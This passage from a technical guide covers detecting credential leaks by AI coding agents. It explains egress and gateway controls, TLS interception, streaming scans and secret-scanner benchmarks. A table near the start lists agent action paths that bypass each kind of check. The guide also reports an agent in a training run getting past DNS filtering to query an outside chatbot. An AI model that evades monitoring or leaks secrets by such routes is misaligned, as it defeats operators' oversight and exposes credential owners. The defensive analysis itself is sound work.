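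| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Direct file or network operation by the harness, use of a local relay, background process, or request from a tool server (4 paths) | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Job passed to a scheduler or similar service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Conditional |
| Tool call inside another tool, or an MCP operation other than a tool call (2 paths) | Conditional | Conditional | Bypassed | Checked |
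| Work passed to another agent | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Checked |
| Harness acting on model output without a tool call | Bypassed | Conditional | Bypassed | Checked |

An operator can use the rows as a checklist, striking out the ones that the agent's environment makes impossible and finding a control for each of the others. The list may be incomplete, because the researchers compiled it from existing harnesses, in discussion with two AI models, and couldn't prove that these fifteen paths are the only ones.

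A gateway alone checks only HTTP calls to tool servers, because the harness sends it no other traffic. It doesn't cover messages between the harness and a local tool server, which stay on the same machine, or a script's web requests, which go straight to their destinations.

Default-deny egress prevents scripts from bypassing the gateway. The network refuses every outgoing connection that the operator hasn't listed, so if only the gateway is listed, a script can't send a message directly to another server. The gateway never reads the blocked message. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) describes software called OpenShell, which works this way and also ties each permitted destination to particular programs. For example, a package installer might be allowed to reach a registry that the agent's other programs can't. OpenShell also logs the destination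 and program for every refused connection, so the operator has a record of attempts even if no traffic is decrypted. The page is NVIDIA's own description of its product and includes no test results.

Local tool servers need a separate arrangement. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a design in which the operator configures the harness to launch a proxy in place of each server. The proxy starts the server and relays messages between it and the harness. Maxwell states that this covers every tool call only if the agent has no shell or web tool outside the proxy, and leaves network exfiltration to a separate egress proxy. The deployment agent doesn't meet this condition because `run_command` gives it a shell.

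Inspection also needs to cover name lookups. Before connecting to a server by name, a program normally asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the server's address, and this request doesn't pass through a proxy that handles only web traffic. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training run had got past DNS filtering and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

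### Measured coverage in guardscope

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to test such predictions on running systems. Its workload of 15 actions covers only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls to a local server, direct operations by the harness, and direct network connections. The predictions for the other 11 paths, and all conditional outcomes, are based on analysis alone.

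A script replayed the actions through a real harness, so no language model took part and every run was the same. A separate kernel sensor recorded which actions took effect, and guardscope compared the sensor's record with the control's own log. Each run started only after the control had refused a test action that its policy forbade. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would have looked like one the agent had bypassed.

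The results matched the predictions on all four paths. On its own, the gateway recorded decisions only for HTTP tool calls. When the researchers added default-deny egress, both direct network actions failed, and the kernel sensor confirmed the failures. A harness check combined with a gateway covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, including file writes, process launches and access to credentials, took effect without any check. Adding the gateway to the harness check gave the operator more detail about the same calls but covered no additional actions.

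The kernel results were weaker than they appear in the table. A kernel control could in principle check 13 of the 15 paths, but ActPlane, the product tested, checked only seven of the 15 actions. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network message because it reacts only to the kernel events its developers chose to monitor. It did stop one process launch.

Checking an action makes it possible to find a leak but does not guarantee it. The researchers did not measure whether the controls made correct decisions, and a badly written rule could let through a checked message containing the AWS key.

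Operators should also test whether their own harness checks can inspect calls to file tools. The paper says direct operations bypass harness checks, and its examples include Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files. Elsewhere, it uses a `read_file` call to illustrate what a harness check can inspect. The deployment agent opened the settings file with this kind of call, so the test would show whether a harness check could inspect that step.

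### TLS interception

Web traffic normally uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts a connection and lets the client verify the server's identity. The server presents a certificate that links its name to a public key. The client accepts the certificate if it is signed by a certificate authority (CA) in the client's trust store, which lists the CAs the client trusts.

A gateway doesn't have to interfere with this process. The harness connects to the gateway by name, the gateway presents its own certificate, and it then opens a separate connection to the provider. An egress proxy has to decrypt connections to servers that it doesn't own, which takes more preparation:

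1. The operator creates a private CA and adds its certificate to the trust store on the agent's machine. The CA's private key stays with the proxy.
2. The harness tries to connect to the provider at, say, `api.anthropic.com`, and the network settings send the connection to the proxy.
3. The proxy opens its own TLS session with the real server and verifies the server's certificate.
4. The proxy creates a certificate for `api.anthropic.com`, signs it with the private CA and presents it to the harness, which accepts it.
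5. The proxy decrypts the harness's request, scans the plaintext, encrypts the request again with the keys of the other session and sends it to the provider. Responses go through the same steps in reverse.

Traffic passes through two encrypted sessions, and the proxy holds the plaintext in memory between them. The harness can no longer verify the provider itself, because it receives only the proxy's certificate. If the proxy skipped the verification in step 3, a server impersonating the provider could collect the whole conversation, and the harness would not detect it.

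Some clients reject the proxy's certificate. Many programs use their own trust stores instead of the operating system's, so the operator has to add the private CA to each one. Other programs use certificate pinning, which accepts only a particular certificate or key for a server. Under mutual TLS, the server also requires a certificate from the client, and the proxy can't supply one without the client's private key.

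Developers often push code over SSH, an encrypted protocol that a TLS proxy can't read. An operator who wants to scan published files can block SSH and have the agent push over HTTPS. If a client can't accept interception, the operator has to either refuse its connections or let them through and record a gap in coverage.

Once the proxy has the plaintext, it can apply rules to individual requests. NVIDIA suggests letting an agent fetch data from a service with GET requests while blocking the POST and PUT requests that upload data. This rule would stop many file uploads, but not the request to the image address that ended in `?id=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, because programs fetch images with GET requests and the key ID is in the address.

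### What remains visible without decryption

A proxy that can't decrypt a connection can still record its destination address, its timing and the approximate amount of data in each direction. It can usually read the server's name too, because the client sends the name unencrypted when it starts a TLS session. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name where both sides support it.

These details can reveal a connection to a server that the agent has never used before, or a large upload to a tracker that normally receives short comments. The amount of data is a poor sign of a leak on the provider stream. Suppose a task has 40 requests, each of which adds 5 KB to the conversation, and the harness resends the whole conversation every time. The total upload is 5 × (1 + 2 + ... + 40) = 4,100 KB, although the conversation contains only 200 KB. The 20 characters of an AWS access key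 ID make no noticeable difference to either figure.

### Decompression and parsing

Even after decryption, a search may miss a credential because clients and servers often compress message bodies, and a compressed key no longer matches the pattern for a key. The proxy therefore has to decompress the body before searching it. It also needs a limit on the decompressed size, because a small compressed body can expand until it fills the proxy's memory. The proxy should log any message over the limit as unscanned, so that no one later counts it as clean.

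The next step is to parse the messages. Most model and MCP messages use JSON, a text format that can write the same character in several ways. For example, some JSON software writes a slash as `\/`. This turns the 40-character dummy secret in AWS's documentation, `wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY`, into 42 characters, so a search for the original string misses it. A JSON parser restores the slashes.

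Tool arguments in OpenAI's format need two rounds of parsing, because the arguments are a JSON document stored as a string inside another JSON document. A line break in a private key becomes `\n` in the inner document and `\\n` in the outer one. A detector that expects a real line break after the key's opening line will miss the key unless the proxy parses both documents.

The parser should also label each string with its source, such as a header, a tool result, an argument or the visible answer. The detector needs the label to distinguish the provider's API key in a request header, where it belongs, from the same key in the body.

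### Streamed responses

Providers can send a model's response in small pieces while the model is still producing it. Users don't have to wait for the complete answer, but a credential can end up in two pieces. In a simplified version of Anthropic's format, with most fields left out, part of the `add_comment` call might arrive like this:

```
data: {"index":1,"delta":{"partial_json":"Fixed. AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=AKIAIOSF"}}

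data: {"index":1,"delta":{"partial_json":"ODNN7EXAMPLE ..."}}
```

Searching either line alone finds no complete key. Joining the raw lines doesn't help, because brackets and field names would separate the two halves. The proxy has to parse each event, extract the new text and append it to earlier text with the same `index`, which identifies the part of the response the text belongs to.

An overlap buffer lets the proxy search a response as it arrives, so users keep the benefit of streaming. The scanner keeps the end of the text it has already searched and puts it in front of the next piece. If the longest credential it looks for has *L* characters, it needs to keep *L* − 1 of them, because an incomplete credential can have at most that many characters in the earlier text. For AWS access key IDs, which have 20 characters, the buffer holds 19.

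| Text that the scanner searches | Complete key? |
|---|---|
| `Fixed. AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=AKIAIOSF` | No |
| `ODNN7EXAMPLE ...`, without a buffer | No |
| `ESS_KEY_ID=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE ...`, with the last 19 characters in front | Yes |

The 19 characters must come from all the text joined so far, not just the latest piece, or the scanner will miss a key that arrives in three pieces. Some patterns also test the character on each side of the key, to avoid matching part of a longer string. These patterns cover 22 characters, so the buffer has to hold 21. A private key can run to well over a thousand characters, so it may be simpler to collect the whole block before searching it.

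If the proxy forwards each piece immediately, it finds the key too late to stop it, because the first eight characters reach the harness before the scanner finds the other twelve. To prevent this, the proxy can hold back the contents of the buffer until the next piece arrives, which delays the visible answer by a few words. For tool calls, it can withhold the end of the call until the scan is complete, because a harness normally waits for complete arguments before it runs a tool.

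### The cost of holding secrets in plaintext

An inspection proxy holds in plaintext every secret that passes through it, and gateways often store provider keys too. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway for model traffic, had several security failures in 2026 that are relevant to this risk.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The added code searched the machine for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled the project's own. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that its build pipeline used. Customers who ran the official Docker image of the gateway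 were not affected, because the image pinned the versions of its components.

The malicious code searched the machine for stored secrets, and LiteLLM doesn't report that the code read messages passing through the gateway. The incident is therefore stronger evidence of the risk to a gateway's machine than of the risk of decrypting traffic. The code sent the stolen data in an ordinary web request to an address the gateway had no reason to contact, so a default-deny egress rule on the machine would probably have blocked it.

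Inspecting plaintext traffic can itself expose credentials, as an incident that LiteLLM dates to 18 March 2026 shows. LiteLLM's gateway lets operators add guardrails, which check the contents of messages. According to LiteLLM, if a custom guardrail returned the complete request, the gateway could log the request's headers, including API keys in plaintext. A leak detector built as such a guardrail could therefore have exposed the keys it was checking. From the logs, the keys could spread to other monitoring systems, where more people could read them.

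On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. This time the public Docker images were also affected, for more than two and a half hours, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The security company Wiz found that the code queried the gateway's database of provider credentials, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The attackers had started with a leaked master key for an internal system. The key had been in a public repository since May, and LiteLLM's team had noticed the leak but never revoked the key.

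Ordinary software flaws can expose the same keys. Researchers at the security company Check Point found a flaw that let any user of a vulnerable LiteLLM gateway redirect the gateway's requests to an outside server and capture the provider's API key (ITPro, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*). LiteLLM has since fixed the flaw.

Operators can limit what a compromised proxy exposes. In its demonstration setup, Tuskira's gateway stores up to 1 MiB of every model request and response for operators to view, but one setting turns this off. A detector can log a credential's type and where it appeared without logging the credential itself. Operators can also restrict decryption to the destinations that need it and delay installing new versions of the proxy.

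The private CA's key needs protection too, because anyone who steals it can create a certificate for any website, and the agent's machine will accept it. A stolen key puts fewer machines at risk if the operator creates a separate CA for each deployment and installs it only in the agent's environment.

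## Recognising credentials in the traffic

After decryption and parsing, the detector has plain strings with labels such as "header" or "tool argument", and must identify which contain credentials. Scanners combine several methods. They usually start with the most specific ones, which need little compute, and use the slower or less reliable ones on the remaining strings.

### Vendor formats

Many companies issue keys in a recognisable format. AWS access key IDs usually start with `AKIA`, so a scanner can find them with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings:

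`\bAKIA[A-Z0-9]{16}\b`

This pattern matches `AKIA` followed by 16 capital letters or digits. Each `\b` marks a word boundary, where a letter, digit or underscore meets any other kind of character or either end of the text. The boundaries keep the pattern from matching part of a longer string. The pattern finds `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE` in the settings file, the `add_comment` call and the image address, even though the surrounding text differs.

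A pattern that matches a fixed prefix misses the secret half of an AWS key, which is 40 characters long and has no such prefix. A pattern for any 40 characters from the secret's alphabet would find it, but would also match every Git commit hash, the 40-digit identifier of a saved change.

Format rules raise false alarms on strings that have the right form but grant no access, such as the AWS dummy. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) found that a pattern for keys to the payment service Stripe also matched `sk_live_11111111111111`. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 572 matches for API-key patterns in posts by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, including at least one string in Anthropic's key format. Such a match could be a working key or a placeholder.

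Small mistakes in a pattern can cause a scanner to miss real keys. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tests GitHub Autopilot, a scanner Mishra wrote, on credentials generated from the scanner's own rules and placed in 12 contexts, such as a quoted assignment, a web address and a function call. The rules found at least 99.7% of the credentials in ten of the contexts, but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. The pattern fails because it requires a word boundary after the key, and there is none between a hyphen and the quotation mark that often follows a key in code, since neither is a word character. Keys for the email service SendGrid can contain 64 different characters, including the hyphen, so the rule would miss about one SendGrid key in 64.

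Mishra found a different mistake in version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner. For six of the nine credential types it detected in the test, Gitleaks recognised a key only at the end of the text or before one of a few characters, such as a quotation mark, a space or a semicolon. It therefore found an AWS key in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but missed it in `f(AKIA...)` and in a web address that continued with `&`. A backslash isn't an accepted character either, and the characters `\n` follow the key ID in the raw JSON of the deployment agent's `read_file` result. This version would probably miss a real key there unless the proxy had parsed the JSON and restored the line break.

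Scanners' own test suites rarely reveal these mistakes, because the sample keys in a suite tend to all appear in the same kind of quoted assignment. Repairs also need testing. Mishra's first correction for the hyphen problem made two rules miss keys they had previously found.

### Checksums and internal structure

Some credentials contain a checksum, a few characters that the issuer calculates from the rest. The scanner repeats the calculation and discards any match whose checksum is wrong. GitHub's personal access tokens, for example, start with `ghp_` and end with six characters that encode a 32-bit checksum. A made-up string in the same format passes by chance about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so the check removes nearly all placeholders.

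The check also discards a real token if the model mistyped one character, even though the message still reveals the rest. Most of the remaining false alarms are tokens that GitHub issued and later revoked, because revoking a token doesn't change its checksum.

Where a format has no checksum, a scanner may be able to test the credential's structure. A JSON Web Token (JWT), which many websites use to keep users logged in, has three encoded parts separated by dots, and the first part decodes to a short JSON header. Gitleaks tests this structure. In one of Mishra's comparisons, the sample JWTs had random characters in each part, so Gitleaks rejected them. The benchmark counted these rejections as failures, and Gitleaks had a recall of 80%. With correctly structured tokens, its recall was 90%.

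### Nearby key names

The AWS secret has no prefix, but in a settings file it normally follows the name `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`. A context rule matches a loosely defined value, such as any 40 characters from the right alphabet, only if a name like this or another suitable keyword is nearby.

Recognising credentials by variable name fails when the name is missing. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) gives an example from websites, where build tools shorten variable names to save space. A scanner that recognises `subscriptionKey = "abc123xyz789"` may miss `b:"abc123xyz789"`. Agents can also separate names from values. If an agent runs `echo $AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, the name is in the tool call and the result contains only the value. A scanner that reads model traffic can match the name to the value, because the call and its result share an identifier.

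Matching on keywords causes many false alarms. Basak and colleagues describe a rule in TruffleHog, another open-source scanner, that looked for about 20 characters near the word "gitlab". It reported part of a documentation address, `add-a-file-using-the-`, as a GitLab token. Other tools treated `pwd` as the name of a password, but in a shell `pwd` prints the current directory, and coding agents run it often. Many requests to model providers also contain a setting called `max_tokens`, which limits the length of the answer, so a rule that reacts to "token" needs to test the value as well.

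### Shannon entropy

Random keys use many different characters in similar proportions, while ordinary text repeats a few. Shannon entropy measures this in bits per character:

*H* = −Σ *p(c)* log₂ *p(c)*

Here *p(c)* is the share of the string's characters that are *c*, and the sum includes each different character once. In `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, which has 20 characters:

- `A` appears three times and contributes 0.15 × 2.74 = 0.41.
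- `E`, `I`, `N` and `O` appear twice each and contribute 4 × 0.10 × 3.32 = 1.33.
- The other nine characters appear once each and contribute 9 × 0.05 × 4.32 = 1.94.

The total is about 3.68 bits per character, so a scanner with a threshold of 3.5 flags the string and one with a threshold of 4.0 does not.

The length of a string limits its entropy. A string of *n* characters has the highest entropy, log₂ *n*, when every character is different and so has a share of 1/*n*. A 20-character key therefore can't exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32, however random it is. A string needs at least 12 characters to pass a threshold of 3.5 and at least 17 to pass 4.0. The size of the alphabet also limits entropy. Hexadecimal strings never exceed 4.0 at any length because they have only 16 possible characters.

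| String | Length | Highest possible entropy | Actual entropy | Above 3.5? | Above 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Harbour2024`, a plausible password | 11 | 3.46 | 3.10 | No | No |
| `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE` | 20 | 4.32 | 3.68 | Yes | No |
| `ThisIsAReallyLongString` | 23 | 4.52 | 4.09 | Yes | Yes |
| AWS's dummy secret key | 40 | 5.32 | 4.66 | Yes | Yes |
| A typical commit hash (hexadecimal) | 40 | 4.00 | About 3.7 | Usually | No |

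A fixed threshold therefore treats strings differently because of their length and alphabet. At 4.0, the scanner finds AWS's secret key but ignores the key ID and every hexadecimal key. At 3.5, it finds the key ID and most long hexadecimal keys, but it also flags most commit hashes, which coding agents handle constantly. No threshold separates the English phrase in the table from the keys. Basak and colleagues use the same phrase to show that TruffleHog's entropy test could not distinguish it from a random-looking 47-character string, which scores 4.12 by the formula.

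Dividing each entropy score by its highest possible value doesn't help much. The phrase reaches 90% of its maximum, AWS's secret key 88% and the key ID 85%. Entropy depends on how often each character appears, not their order, so `ABCDEFGHIJKLMNOPQRST` gets the highest possible score for its length.

Web pages contain many high-entropy strings that aren't secrets, such as hashed file names and encoded images. Agent traffic also contains random tool-call identifiers and screenshots that the harness encodes as text. Gorijala therefore reports a value only if it has an entropy of at least 3.5 and a name such as `apiKey` or `clientSecret`. This removes much of the noise, but it also misses keys without names, which the entropy test was partly meant to find.

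### Fingerprints of the organisation's own secrets

An organisation that keeps its credentials in a central store can search the traffic for those exact values. This works for a password like `Harbour2024`, which has no fixed format, may appear without a name such as `password` nearby, and is too low in entropy for an entropy check to flag.

If the proxy held a full copy of the store, however, anyone who broke into the proxy would get every credential. The operator can instead give the proxy a list of hashes, which are fixed-length values that are easy to calculate from the secrets and hard to reverse. The scanner hashes candidate strings from each message and checks whether the results are in the list. Ordinary hashes protect short passwords poorly, since a thief could hash millions of likely passwords and compare them with the list. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the thief doesn't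 also have the key, so the operator should store the key apart from the list.

A hash matches only the complete value, so the scanner has to hash exactly the characters that make up the password. It can split the text at spaces and punctuation, which is fast but fails if a password contains punctuation or directly follows other letters. Alternatively, it can hash every run of characters that is the same length as a password in the list. For a 200 KB conversation and 30 different lengths, that means about six million hashes. When the harness resends the conversation, the scanner can skip the part it has already searched.

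Fingerprints miss any secret that isn't in the store. In the NordLayer incident with Confluence, an employee supplied their own API token, which a central list might not have included. Weak passwords cause false alarms. If a test database has the password `postgres`, the scanner raises an alarm whenever someone mentions the database program by that name. The operator can leave such values off the list, but it's safer to change the password.

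A match also identifies the credential, so the scanner can look it up in the list of permitted flows and find, for example, that the AWS secret key has no permitted recipient. A format rule can only show that the string looks like an AWS key, which might be the organisation's, a customer's or an example from a tutorial.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples what credentials and their surroundings look like. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that does this for eight kinds of private data, including one labelled `secret`. The model divides the text into short pieces and estimates whether each one begins, continues or ends an item of private data. A second step chooses the most probable consistent sequence of labels, so that a long key is marked as a single item. The operator can adjust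 this step to find more secrets or raise fewer false alarms.

Such a model can use ordinary language as context. In "log in as shop, it's Harbour2024 until Friday", no format or key name marks the password, but a person would recognise it, and a good classifier might too. The model also runs on a laptop, so a proxy could use it without sending the text to another company.

According to its developers, the model can miss new credential formats, project-specific tokens, and secrets split up by surrounding syntax. It can also wrongly flag hashes, placeholders and sample keys. The developers deliberately excluded sample keys from the `secret` category, so the model should not flag AWS's dummy key, `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`. An operator who tests the model with that key could wrongly conclude that it misses real AWS keys. Changing what the model labels as a secret requires further training, whereas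 changing a format rule requires editing one line.

Some scanners use a general language model to review matches from simpler rules. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a scanner for live web traffic with this as an optional step. If the operator chooses a remote model, the scanner sends it each matched value with some surrounding text, and shortens the value only if it has more than 40 characters. AWS secret keys have exactly 40, so the company running the model would receive them in full. The step is off by default, and the operator can avoid this leak by using a model on the same machine.

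### Live checks

The most direct way to check whether a credential works is to use it. With both parts of an AWS key, a scanner can sign a request that only looks up which account the key belongs to. The request changes nothing in the account, and a normal reply means the key works. This helps an operator decide which alarms to handle first, since many exposed credentials don't work, including most of those GitGuardian found in Claude Code's settings files.

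A negative result is less informative, because the scanner may not be able to reach a database behind a firewall, and some keys work only from certain network addresses. The scanner can't test an AWS key ID without its secret. A positive result can still be a false alarm, as when the provider's API key appears in the header of a model request, where it belongs.

Live checks have side effects that the other methods don't. Gorijala advises against them for scanning web applications, because they leave entries in the issuing company's logs, can trigger security alerts and reveal to defenders that someone is testing the system. An operator who scans its own agents may accept that, but there are further risks:

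- The scanner may identify the wrong issuer. Many services use keys of 32 hexadecimal digits, and sending a key to the wrong one is a new leak.
- The credential may belong to a stranger, for example if the agent read it in a public issue. Logging in with it may be illegal.
- Repeated failed logins can lock an account, and testing a single-use token uses it up.
- If the credential is a canary, a fake planted to reveal leaks, the check itself sets off the alarm.

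A check also takes time and depends on another company's service, so it is better for investigating an alarm than for deciding whether to stop a message. One check per credential is enough, however many messages contain it.

### Passwords inside commands

Suppose the deployment agent backs up a database with this command:

`mysqldump -u shop -pHarbour2024 orders`

The password follows `-p`, the option for passwords in MySQL's tools. No vendor issued it, so it matches no format rule and has no checksum. The word "password" doesn't appear. The string has 11 characters, so its entropy can't reach 3.5 bits per character. A scanner that relies on these rules misses it, yet anyone who can connect to the database can use it. Apiiro found many such passwords in Claude Code's settings files.

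A rule for detecting passwords in commands has to include the program's name. The option `-p` can mark a password, but in `mkdir -p logs` it creates any missing parent folders, and in `ssh -p 22` it selects a port. A rule that treated every `-p` as a password would therefore raise false alarms throughout a coding agent's work. If the rule includes the program's name, the scanner can find the password by its position, but the operator needs a separate rule for each program that accepts one.

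Database addresses are easier to recognise because many programs write them in the same format. In `mongodb://root:s123@128.5.6.11:27017`, the password is the text between the second colon and the `@`. *AssetHarvester* (Basak, English and colleagues, 2024) combined such patterns with an analysis of how values move through a program to match passwords with the databases they protect. On 1,791 pairs from public Python projects, the tool had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%. In the study, the password `123456` protected a customer database with a public address, while a much stronger-looking password protected only a test database on the developer's own computer. The address is therefore a better guide to the urgency of an alarm than the password's appearance.

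In a sample of 100 pairs of passwords and addresses, the password and the address were in the same string in 54 cases and in different files in 7. A scanner that reads only one outgoing web request can't match a password in one file to an address in another. A scanner that reads the provider stream sometimes can, because a request to the provider includes every file that the agent has read so far.

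### Encoded and encrypted values

Patterns and fingerprints compare characters, so they fail if a program or person has changed those characters. In a laboratory test of credential leaks by agents, *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) found that searching for the literal value had an F1 score of only 0.51 out of 1, while approximate matching scored 0.62. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

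Many transformations are routine and have no hostile purpose. Web programs often send a username and password in a header that encodes them in Base64, a way of writing any data with 64 common characters. For the user `deploy` and the password `Harbour2024`, the header is:

`Authorization: Basic ZGVwbG95OkhhcmJvdXIyMDI0`

A search for the password finds nothing here. If the scanner decodes the value, it gets `deploy:Harbour2024`, and the fingerprint matches. Decoding can also restore slashes written as `%2F` in a web address, and text stored as hexadecimal digits. The scanner should search both the original and decoded versions, because a random key may be valid Base64 and decode to nonsense. It also needs limits on how many layers it decodes and how large the result may become. Each extra version adds text that the rules could match by accident.

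A scanner can decode a value only when it knows the method and has all the data the method requires. It normally can't read encrypted values because the key is elsewhere. SecretSifter can decrypt one kind of encrypted website configuration because developers put the key in the same file as the encrypted text. A clean scan therefore means only that the message contains no credential in a form the scanner can read and recognise.

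### The 2023 comparison and later tests

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 public repositories with 15,084 known secrets. GitHub's own scanner had the highest precision, 75%, while five of the others were below 7%. The paper's text gives the recall of GitHub's scanner as 6%, but the results table shows 3% and 36%. Recall is 3% when every copy of a secret counts and a match must have the right commit, file and line. It is 36% when each distinct secret counts once and a match anywhere in the repository is accepted. The same research group later cited the 3% figure.

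The difference also matters for network traffic. If the harness sends a key 39 times, an operator needs to find it only once to know that someone has to replace it, but a scanner has to catch all 39 copies to keep the key from leaving.

Gitleaks had the best recall, 88% of distinct secrets, with a precision of 46%. It also found 51 of the 60 distinct passwords, compared with 14 for GitHub's scanner and 10 for TruffleHog. These results probably overstate its recall. According to *AssetHarvester*, the benchmark's creators used Gitleaks and TruffleHog to collect the candidates they then labelled by hand, so a password that neither tool could find would not have been in the test.

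The 2023 versions are now out of date, and newer tests have different results but no clear winner. Mishra compared three scanners on 400 generated credentials of ten types. Recall was 100% for GitHub Autopilot, 80% to 90% for Gitleaks and 60% for TruffleHog. But each scanner found either every sample of a type or none, so the test effectively had ten results per scanner rather than 400. None of the differences was statistically significant.

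The context of each credential had a large effect on detection. TruffleHog ignored an AWS key ID on its own but detected the key when the secret was in the same file. This is reasonable because the ID alone gives no access, but it means TruffleHog would not flag the deployment agent's comment if the comment quoted only the ID. Across the credential types that TruffleHog covers, it detected 67% when each was alone in a file and 100% when a file held several.

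The number of false alarms also depended on the test material. On artificial examples, Mishra's scanner raised 17, while Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised none. On 292,527 lines of real code, Mishra's scanner raised 10, Gitleaks 61 and TruffleHog 68. Most of the false alarms from Gitleaks and TruffleHog came from Mishra's own project, which contains many fake keys for testing. Excluding that project, the totals were 10 for Mishra's scanner, 12 for Gitleaks and 27 for TruffleHog.

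### SecretSifter on web traffic

SecretSifter is closer to an inspection proxy, because it reads what web servers send to browsers. It has 134 rules for vendor formats and 52 that also require a keyword, and its default entropy threshold is 3.5. Further filters discard placeholders, common settings and other known noise. Its developer, Gorijala, tested it and eight other scanners at their default settings on 198 real values from the JavaScript of 56 applications.

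| Scanner | Values found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 158 | 24 | 86.8% | 79.8% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 8 | 89.9% | 35.9% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 1,402 | 4.3% | 31.8% |
| JSluice | 62 | 89 | 41.1% | 31.3% |
| Titus | 40 | 11 | 78.4% | 20.2% |
| Four others | 2 to 12 | 0 to 8 | 46.7% to 100% | 1.0% to 6.1% |

SecretFinder and TruffleHog found similar numbers of values, but SecretFinder raised 175 times as many false alarms. It has no filters comparable to TruffleHog's, so its general patterns matched file hashes and other constants in the code.

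SecretSifter's lead comes partly from 37 encrypted configuration blocks, which it decrypted and the other scanners did not recognise. Of the remaining 161 values, it found 121 (75%) and TruffleHog found 71 (44%). Gorijala then added six rules for common credential types in this collection to the four scanners that accept custom rules. With those rules, the best of the four no longer differed significantly from SecretSifter on the 161 values. An operator may therefore gain as much from writing a few rules for the organisation's own credentials as from changing scanners.

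All 198 values came from a single engagement with one organisation, and Gorijala had developed several of SecretSifter's detection categories knowing which credentials that organisation used. The scanner would therefore probably achieve less than 79.8% in an unfamiliar environment.

Forty of the values are identifiers, such as an application's ID, which aren't secrets on their own but which an attacker needs in order to use a secret from the same file. Gorijala didn't recalculate the results without them, but the published totals set some limits. Even if SecretSifter found all 40, it found 118 of the 158 actual secrets, so its recall on those is at least 75%. An operator who considers the identifiers harmless would count them as false alarms, which could lower precision to 118/182, or 65%.

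The test also used web applications, whose JavaScript differs from the mix of conversation, commands and tool results in agent traffic. The test data contained few plain passwords, which are common in commands. Neither percentage can be assumed to hold for agent traffic without a new test.

Even several scanners run together miss some credentials. In the companion study, Gorijala tested the same nine scanners on a related set of 194 credentials, adding the six extra rules to those that accepted them. Twenty-seven of the credentials (13.9%) were missed by all nine scanners and found only when an analyst read the code.

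## Recognising tool calls and judging where they send data

Scanners miss some credentials, so a detector also needs signs of a leak that don't depend on recognising the secret. A tool call can provide one, because it often shows where the agent is sending data even when nothing in the text looks like a key. The detector has to find the calls in the traffic before it can judge them.

### Typed fields and MCP messages

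Providers label the tool calls in their responses. A detector looks for blocks of type `tool_use` in Anthropic's format or `function_call` in OpenAI's, and reads the tool's name and arguments from them. The labels are reliable because the harness also uses them to determine what to execute.

If the harness resends the conversation, later requests contain the same tool calls. The detector can recognise the copies by the call's identifier and judge each call once, when it arrives from the provider and before the harness executes it.

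In Model Context Protocol (MCP) traffic, a tool call is a message whose `method` is `tools/call` and whose `params.name` is the tool's name. The protocol's July 2026 revision also requires clients to repeat both values in the HTTP headers `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, so that a gateway can sort requests without parsing their bodies. Model Context Protocol (2026) includes an example call from the previous revision, which has the tool's name only in the body.

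The headers are convenient for sorting traffic, but it is unsafe to rely on them when deciding which calls to block. Model Context Protocol's rules forbid gateways from trusting the header values in security decisions, because a model or a hostile client may have chosen them. A server that reads the body must reject a request whose headers and body don't match, but servers on the older revision don't have to check. An inspector that can block calls should therefore take the tool's name from the body and refuse any request whose header names a different tool.

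Some of the data in an MCP call can be outside the `arguments` field:

- **Copied parameters.** A tool definition can make the client copy a parameter into a header that starts with `Mcp-Param-`, sometimes in Base64. The specification advises developers not to do this with passwords or keys, but some may do it anyway.
- **Answers from the user.** If a server needs more information during a call, the client repeats the call with the user's answers in a field called `inputResponses`. The repeated call has a new identifier, so a detector may also count one action twice.
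- **Addresses of documents.** A client can fetch a document from a server with `resources/read`, which isn't a tool call but contains an address.

A detector that scans only `arguments` misses a password in any of these places.

Tool names can also be ambiguous. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a name should be unique within one server, but two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. A rule that permits `search` would then cover both. The specification recommends that a proxy combining several servers add a prefix to each tool name. It also warns that the names servers give themselves may not be unique, so the operator should choose the prefixes.

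### Calls written as ordinary text

Some models write their tool calls as text, and other software converts the text into typed fields. If the conversion fails, the call stays in the visible answer. Some harnesses skip the conversion and read calls directly from the text. In both cases the detector has to search the text for something that looks like a call, such as a JSON object with a `name` and `arguments`.

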